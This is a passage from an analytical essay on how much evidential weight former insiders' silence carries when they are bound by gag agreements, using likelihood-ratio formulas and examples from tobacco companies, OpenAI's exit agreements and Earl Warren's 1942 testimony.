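None of this directly measures how gag agreements affect disclosures about a dangerous product. The three laws would not have allowed DeNoble to publish his experiments on nicotine and acetaldehyde, because the experiments were neither harassment nor an unlawful act in the workplace. It is unclear whether the laws would have covered Wigand's complaint about coumarin in pipe tobacco, which was a danger to customers. Glassdoor asks people on its review form not to post trade secrets or confidential information, so an engineer who followed those instructions could not have reported a secret test there.

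The news study found no significant change in financial news, which the laws did not free employees to discuss. This fits the record at OpenAI, where former staff released only from the ban on criticism mostly criticised the company's conduct. It is only a hint that information still under contract stays private, because ordinary employees may have had little financial news to give. The study also found no significant increase in news about industrial accidents.

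All three laws also protected employees from retaliation, so people may have spoken up because they felt safer in their jobs rather than because their contracts had changed. For the Glassdoor reviews, the comparison between industries partly addresses this problem, since protection from retaliation applied in every industry but ratings fell more in those where the agreements were common. Comparisons between states alone cannot separate the two causes. The problem is serious for the findings on working conditions, because Johnson, Schwab and Koval found in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (2022) that earlier state laws against retaliatory dismissal had substantially reduced injuries.

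Publicity is another possible cause. Sojourner had not expected much change at first, according to the Star Tribune, because few employees were likely to have heard of the new rules. But news coverage of gag agreements peaked in the three states in the year before the laws took effect. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for this coverage in the 2022 draft, the estimated fall in ratings shrank by about a fifth, and the fall in hidden job titles by about a quarter. Ratings had also dropped temporarily after the scandal over film producer Harvey Weinstein, more than a year before any of these laws.

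Employers as well as employees reacted to the laws. Chen, Ma and Zhang found in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* that laws weakening the agreements in harassment cases reduced the hiring of women at American startups by about 8%, with the effect concentrated among junior women. If companies hire fewer of the people most likely to have something to report, later complaints will understate what the agreements had concealed. The reaction also suggests some employers thought the old agreements had protected them.

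The most important difference may be how easily an employer can identify the person who speaks. A Glassdoor reviewer can be hard to pick out among thousands of colleagues, and Holstead and colleagues found that firms with more employees accounted for the increase in non-financial news. If only four researchers have seen an alarming test result, their employer can easily narrow down who disclosed it. Lifting a restriction would probably help those researchers less than it would help a shop assistant with a bullying manager, because the researchers would still have reason to fear for their careers and friendships.

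Even so, an agreement that deters a bad review might not deter a warning about a product that could kill thousands of people. The four studies cannot show how much the stakes matter, because the laws they examined did not free anyone to give such a warning. DeNoble's years of silence about nicotine suggest that a danger to the public is not always enough to make an insider speak.

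## How much an insider's silence weighs

Studies of the 2019 and 2020 state laws found that gag agreements hold back complaints, but an outsider cannot use them to work out how far to discount one former employee's silence. Philosophers and psychologists have studied a more general problem, the argument from silence, which infers that something did not happen because no evidence of it has turned up. Most of their examples concern fossils, ancient texts and unanswered questions, but their methods also work for former employees if adjusted to account for a penalty for telling the truth.

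### When missing evidence counts

*Inference from absence* (Wallach 2019) compares how several writers, including the philosophers Elliott Sober, Christopher Stephens and Timothy McGrew, use probability to assess the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. They agree that the maxim is wrong as it stands, because if finding something would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking and not finding it must make the hypothesis at least slightly less probable. They also agree that the effect is usually small.

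How much an absence of evidence shows depends on how likely the evidence was to turn up. Sober considered fossils, which form rarely and are hard to find. With a one-in-ten chance of finding a fossil that exists, and a small allowance for misleading finds, the likelihood ratio for an empty search is about 0.91, which should barely change anyone's belief about whether the fossil exists. Wallach points out that archaeologists are more likely to find evidence, because people who live somewhere for a generation leave a great deal of durable rubbish. With an 80% chance of finding what is there, the ratio is about 0.22. Archaeologists excavating Et-Tell, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, in the 1930s found almost nothing from the period of the conquest described in the Book of Joshua, and many scholars accepted that the conquest had not happened.

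Michael Strevens, another philosopher Wallach discusses, objects that such ratios can rest on background assumptions that reasonable people dispute. His objection applies strongly to former employees because, while archaeologists broadly agree that villages leave potsherds, nobody has measured how often a chemist who knows of a hidden danger speaks out despite a contract.

Sanford Goldberg asked when a person may dismiss a claim by reasoning that she would have heard about it by now if it were true. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions. Some source must cover the subject, be reliable at finding things out and reporting them, have had enough time to do both, and have stayed silent, and the listener must be someone whom a report would have reached. A gag agreement undermines the reliability condition, because the insider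 may find something out and not report it. If the agreement is secret, the listener will not realise that the condition has failed.

McGrew broke the problem into steps that are easier to estimate. Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018) that a historian should ask how probable it is that a writer would have noticed an event, recorded it if he noticed, and left a record that survived. If each probability is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, each step is still fairly likely but all three together are not, and silence raises that probability to less than 60%.

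For an insider, the steps are noticing the danger, warning someone, and having the warning reach the public. DeNoble noticed the danger and wrote up his results, but his paper did not reach the public. Milstead also considers an argument from second-hand silence. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels inferred that the early bishop Papias did not know two of the Gospels, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. Newspaper readers reason the same way when they infer from the lack of press reports that no insider has raised an alarm. By October 1995 Wigand had given his warning on camera, but CBS had not broadcast it.

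Goldberg has also argued that people in a conversation may normally take a listener's silence as acceptance of what was said. On that view, former researchers who let OpenAI's reassurances pass might seem to endorse them. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) blames some of the theory's worst faults on its distance from the real world, and Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, argues that no universal rule of this kind can explain silence. Goldberg allows for exceptions, and a contract that forbids objecting is an obvious one. His claim is also about conversations, and a former employee who reads a company's press release is hardly in a conversation with the company.

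### The cost of telling the truth

Young and colleagues modeled how people interpret silence. They treat a silent person as someone with a motive, such as a politician who wants voters to believe that a policy worked. If he also believes it worked, he says so. If he believes it failed, he lies when lying is safe and says nothing when lying is risky. A person with no stake in the matter reports what he believes. In this model, silence means that the person either knows nothing or would have to lie to say what he wants to say.

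The model penalises lying but not telling the truth. In the model, a former employee who wants to expose a company and believes it is hiding a danger would therefore always speak. A gag agreement adds a penalty for telling the truth. Young and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and write that the model would need another element to account for total bans on speech or a genuine legal reason for not answering.

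In the first experiment, with 325 participants, the researchers also varied whether the politician ignored the question in the street or in Parliament, where lying was illegal. Participants drew stronger conclusions from silence in Parliament. A separate group of 49 people estimated how biased, knowledgeable and constrained the politician was likely to be. When the researchers put those estimates into the model, its predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the main group's average answers across the eight scenarios. Eight averages are not many, but the result suggests that people usually weigh silence sensibly when the only risk is being caught in a lie.

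The second experiment supported the model less well. Participants read that Keith had said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had committed an offence such as embezzlement. When Keith was Carl's friend, people took his silence as a sign of guilt, as the model predicted. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the model predicted that his silence would suggest innocence, especially if he worked with Carl every day and the question came at an official enquiry. Participants instead drew the stronger conclusion when Keith rarely saw Carl, and when the question came at a party.

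Young and colleagues suspect that participants thought Keith might keep quiet out of loyalty, or because he feared how colleagues would treat him if he informed on one of them. They had not yet found a version of the model that reproduced the results. They also lost almost half the data to a programming error, so the experiment is weak evidence. Still, the model failed in a situation where Keith might have suffered for telling the truth, as people under a gag agreement do.

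### A formula for silence under contract

A simple formula can include that price. "Speaking" here means warning the public that the company is hiding a serious danger. Let $a$ be the probability that an insider who is free to speak does so if the hidden-hazard hypothesis is true. Let $b$ be the probability that she does so if it is false, perhaps because she is mistaken or holds a grudge. Let $d$ be the share of such speech that a gag agreement deters.

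If the hazard exists, an insider under an agreement speaks with probability $a(1-d)$, so she stays silent with probability $1-a(1-d)$. If there is no hazard, she stays silent with probability $1-b(1-d)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for her silence:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1-a(1-d)}{1-b(1-d)}$$

For a person under no agreement, $d$ is 0 and the ratio is $(1-a)/(1-b)$. If the agreement deters everyone, $d$ and the ratio are both 1, and the silence is no evidence. Wallach uses the reciprocal of this formula for excavations, replacing the share of speech that the agreement lets through with the chance of finding a buried object.

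Suppose an insider who is free to speak would raise the alarm 40% of the time if there were a hazard ($a = 0.4$) and 5% of the time if there were none ($b = 0.05$), and that the agreement would stop 90% of these warnings ($d = 0.9$). These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

$$\text{free silence: } \frac{1-0.4}{1-0.05} = \frac{0.60}{0.95} \approx 0.63$$

$$\text{bound silence: } \frac{1-0.4\times 0.1}{1-0.05\times 0.1} = \frac{0.960}{0.995} \approx 0.96$$

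"Free silence" is the silence of a person under no gag agreement, and "bound silence" is the silence of a person under one. If ten people decide independently, the ratio for all ten is the ratio for one person raised to the tenth power. The last column of the table shows the updated probability for an observer who initially gave the hypothesis a probability of 10%.

| Who stays silent | Likelihood ratio | A 10% suspicion becomes |
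|---|---|---|
| One free insider | 0.63 | 6.6% |
| One bound insider | 0.96 | 9.7% |
| Ten free insiders, independently | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Ten bound insiders, independently | 0.70 | 7.2% |

On these numbers, the silence of about thirteen insiders under contract is as much evidence as the silence of one who is free to speak. Ten silent insiders under contract are still some evidence against a hazard, but counting them as free to speak would turn a modest reassurance into near certainty.

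The formula uses the same $d$ whether or not there is a hazard, which is probably its least realistic feature. A person who is sure that a product will kill people has a better reason to break a contract than someone with a vague suspicion. If the agreement deterred only half of the true warnings but nine-tenths of the false ones, the ratio would fall to 0.80 for one silent, bound insider and 0.11 for ten. The case for taking comfort from such silence depends largely on agreements deterring true warnings less than false ones. Two letters and a telephone call were enough to stop DeNoble and Mele, which is a reason for caution about that assumption.

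### Insiders who would not have known

The value of 0.4 for $a$ already assumes that the insider would know of the hazard. Many former employees would not, and they would then be no more likely to speak than if there were no hazard. If $k$ is the probability that the person would know, then:

$$a = 0.4k + 0.05(1-k)$$

| Chance that each person would know | $a$ | One free silence | Ten free silences | Ten bound silences |
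|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.225 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.085 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Silence from an insider who is free to speak but had only a one-in-ten chance of knowing about a problem gives about as little reassurance as silence from one who would certainly know but is bound by a strict contract. An outsider who learns that a former employee is under no agreement therefore still has to ask what that person worked on.

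An insider's job title is an imperfect guide to what they knew. Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson but said he did not know of the company's studies from the 1960s. At an AI company, a recruiter would be unlikely to hear about an alarming test result, while a junior engineer who ran the test would know of it before most executives. The number of people who have left a company is therefore a poor measure of how many could have revealed a particular secret.

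### When many people are silent together

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each person's decision is independent of the others', given the truth about the hazard. Ten former colleagues rarely meet that condition. They may have signed the same form, taken advice from the same lawyer, or each decided to wait for someone else to speak first.

A secret gag agreement is an especially damaging common cause, because all ten people look free. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that all ten have signed one, whether or not there is a hazard. The probability that all ten stay silent is then a weighted average of the two cases:

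$$\text{if there is a hazard: } 0.8 \times 0.60^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.96^{10} \approx 0.138$$

$$\text{if there is none: } 0.8 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.995^{10} \approx 0.669$$

With a one-in-five doubt about a contract, the ratio is about 0.21 instead of 0.01, which makes the silence about twenty times weaker as evidence. A 10% suspicion falls to 2.2%. It would have fallen to 0.1% if the observer had been certain that all ten were free to speak.

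Adding more people helps little. If fifty insiders were independent and free to speak, the ratio would be about one in ten billion. With the same 20% chance that they are all under the agreement, it is 0.12. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from that possibility, because each extra silence adds very little evidence if everyone is bound.

The silence should also make the observer more inclined to suspect a secret agreement, because a shared agreement makes complete silence easier to explain. If the observer initially thought a hazard was 10% likely, ten silences raise the probability of an agreement from 20% to about 30%. The silence is even weaker evidence if a company with something to hide is more likely to use such an agreement. If the chance of an agreement is 40% where there is a hazard and 20% where there is none, the ratio rises to 0.40.

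Silence is also weaker evidence when insiders may all be unaware of the same hazard. Ten people who are free to speak, each with an independent 50% chance of knowing about the hazard, give a ratio of 0.13. If they all worked on one project, so that either all ten would know or none would, the ratio is 0.51. Both problems weakened the evidence from former OpenAI staff's silence before May 2024. Many had signed agreements they could not mention, and members of a team that worked closely together might all have missed the same thing.

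### Silence as proof of concealment

Some people go further and treat silence as a sign that something is wrong. In a well-known example of this mistake, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified to a congressional committee about the state's Japanese Americans on 21 February 1942. There had been no sabotage in California since the war began, and Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because it convinced him that the enemy was holding back its attack for a chosen moment, as at Pearl Harbor (Digital History, *California Attorney General Earl Warren*). He dismissed as immaterial that neither the FBI nor the military had found evidence of sabotage (Los Angeles Times, 2021).

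The government then forced Japanese Americans on the West Coast from their homes. A federal commission later reviewed that decision and found that the government had conceded at every point that it had no evidence of actual sabotage or espionage by people of Japanese descent on the coast. The National Park Service has put the commission's report online.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay that takes the example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, explains the error in terms of probability. A secret network of saboteurs might well lie low for a few months, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if no network exists. If a network had a 95% chance of waiting, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.95, and the quiet should have made Warren slightly less worried. He could fairly say that the quiet did not settle the matter, but not that it strengthened his case.

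Saying that the silence of former staff proves a cover-up is a similar mistake. In the formula, the probability that an insider stays silent is at most 1 if there is a hazard, and it is already 0.95 for a free insider if there is none. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05, even if a company gags everyone who knows of a hazard and nobody else. The observer may keep most of an existing suspicion but has almost no reason to add to it.

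Silence can justify suspicion when an innocent person would be expected to answer. Suppose a journalist asks a former head of safety whether the company concealed a test result. If people who know of no such result say "no" 95% of the time and otherwise decline to answer, while people who know of one decline 70% of the time, a refusal is 14 times as likely (0.70/0.05) from someone who knows of a concealed result. But if a confidentiality agreement makes nine people in ten decline regardless of what they know, and the rest respond as before, a refusal is only about 1.07 times as likely from someone who knows, which makes it almost impossible to tell whether the person is hiding something or just being cautious about the contract.

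### The agreement as a sign of guilt

A routine confidentiality agreement is almost no evidence that a company is hiding a hazard, even though a company with nothing to hide might seem to have no reason to forbid people to talk. The likelihood ratio here is the share of companies with a hidden hazard that use these agreements, divided by the share of other companies that do. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that about 88% of firms used them for at least some staff. If companies without a hidden hazard use them at that rate, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.88, or about 1.14, even if every company with one uses them.

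OpenAI's exit agreement was a stronger sign, because few employers threaten to take back vested equity from people who refuse a lifelong ban on criticism. It showed that the company was unusually determined to avoid criticism, so an observer could reasonably suspect it of hiding other things. But the threat dated from 2019, years before the models that most worried the company's critics, so it cannot have been a response to a danger discovered later.

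A signature also shows little about what the signer knew. According to The Decoder, Jacob Hilton wrote that he had signed OpenAI's agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Someone who knew of a grave danger would have had the same reason to sign as someone who knew of none.

An agreement aimed at one person is much more informative. Brown & Williamson obtained a second, stricter promise from Wigand when it knew that federal investigators had called him as a witness. Perhaps one in twenty companies with nothing to hide would do that while settling a dispute with a former executive, compared with one in four companies that feared what he would say. These figures are guesses, but they give a ratio of 5, which would raise a 10% probability that the company had something to hide to about 36%.

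A company can also enforce a uniform contract selectively. Philip Morris's choices about which results DeNoble could publish were far better evidence of what the company feared than the wording of his contract, which he signed before he found anything.

Uniform and selective agreements mislead outsiders in different ways. A uniform agreement weakens everyone's silence as evidence, including that of people who know nothing. A selective agreement reveals more than a uniform one if outsiders can see it, but it misleads them more if it stays secret, because the company then looks open. Suppose a hundred people leave a company, and the company gags the only three who would know of a hazard. An observer who believes that all hundred are well informed and free to speak will take their silence as overwhelming evidence that there is no hazard. In fact, the silence of the other ninety-seven has a ratio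 of 1, and the silence of the three who are bound lowers the combined ratio only to 0.90.

### Speaking in spite of an agreement

It seems natural that a warning should count for more when the speaker had to break a contract to give it. In the simple version of the formula, however, it doesn't. A bound insider speaks with probability $a(1-d)$ if there is a hazard and $b(1-d)$ if there is none. The ratio for speech is one divided by the other, the $(1-d)$ cancels out, and $a/b$ is left:

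$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1} = 8$$

A free insider's warning has the same ratio of 8. The agreement makes warnings rarer, but if it deters true and false ones equally, the remaining warnings are no more reliable than before.

A warning from an insider bound by an agreement is stronger evidence if the agreement deters false warnings more than true ones. This is plausible because a person with a weak grievance or a half-formed suspicion will seldom risk a lawsuit. If the agreement stopped 80% of true warnings and 95% of false ones, the ratio would be 32. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his equity is good evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI.

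But the filter can also let through less reliable claims. An agreement is less likely to deter someone who expects to gain from speaking, such as through book sales, consulting fees or a new employer's goodwill, and those gains don't depend on the accusation being true. Sincere people can also be wrong. Kokotajlo risked a great deal to be free to speak, but his most specific complaint, about GPT-4 in Bing, was second-hand and disputed. Whether anyone can check a claim matters more than how much the speaker risked to make it.

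An insider's warning also has to be weighed against the silence of other insiders. Archaeologists often disregard a single object found in the wrong layer. Wallach, for example, describes a study that dated the arrival of domestic camels in the southern Levant to the tenth century BC despite one bone fragment from an earlier layer. Suppose that one of ten equally well-placed insiders raises an alarm and the other nine say nothing. If all ten are free and independent, the nine silences outweigh the warning, and the combined ratio is about 0.13. If all ten are under gag agreements, the combined ratio is about 5.8. A company that points out that only one former employee has complained is therefore making a good argument only if the others were free to speak.

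### Declarations of being unbound

In May 2024, during the scandal over OpenAI's exit papers, Cullen O'Keefe, who had recently left the company, said publicly that he had no non-disparagement obligation to it. With a statement like this, outsiders don't have to guess about someone's contract. If nothing else kept him from speaking and he would have known of a hazard, his silence about one would have a ratio of 0.63 instead of 0.96.

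The declaration restores less weight than that, because it did not cover confidentiality. If a confidentiality agreement still deterred 60% of warnings, the ratio for O'Keefe's silence would be about 0.86. The declaration also doesn't show what he would have known. A declaration would be more useful if the person listed the promises they are still under and described the kind of work they saw.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former staff who were not bound by non-disparagement agreements say so in a public list, which would make the silence of the rest more conspicuous. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If an order arrives, the company removes the notice, and customers can infer that it received one without the company disclosing it.

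One commenter noted that warrant canaries are supposed to work because the American government has much less power to make people lie than to make them keep quiet. The commenter knew of no similar limit on private contracts, which might even require a signer to say something false. OpenAI seems unlikely to sue someone for refusing to claim falsely that they are free to speak, but an employer could write its next agreement with canaries in mind.

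A more serious statistical weakness is that silence may be almost no evidence that a person is bound. The post counted over 500 possible signers and seven people who had publicly reported that the terms did not apply to them. If all 500 had been free and only seven had said so, about 98.6% of free people would have made no declaration. Even if every bound person also made none, bound people would be only about 1.01 times as likely as free people to be silent.

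The post's list shows how easily such an inference goes wrong. Its organisers listed former employees in senior policy and safety roles who might be under the agreement, but had to remove Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot after the three reported that they had never signed it. Another participant in the discussion still found the silence of people in such roles surprising, since an active duty not to criticise OpenAI would seem to disqualify someone from evaluating it. That is a fair reason to expect more declarations from them than from ordinary engineers. Asking them directly would be better, because people who are free to answer are much less likely to refuse a direct question than to fail to volunteer the information.

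Public criticism doesn't prove that someone is free of a non-disparagement agreement, either. When one commenter argued that Irving had obviously been willing to disparage OpenAI, another replied that a person bound by an agreement might be careful to say only what he thought he could get away with. Irving said that he was not under any non-disparagement agreement and never had been.

The former employee with METR ties favoured another idea, from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had also worked at OpenAI. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to stop development at a given level of danger, and its employees could anonymously attach corrections that the company would have to display beside them. Every employee would then have a specific claim to contradict and an easy way to do so, which would both raise $a$ and lower $d$. False corrections would also become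 easier, so $b$ would rise and a single correction would prove little. But if several hundred well-placed people trusted the company not to trace them and still left a marked statement uncorrected, their silence would be strong evidence that it was true.
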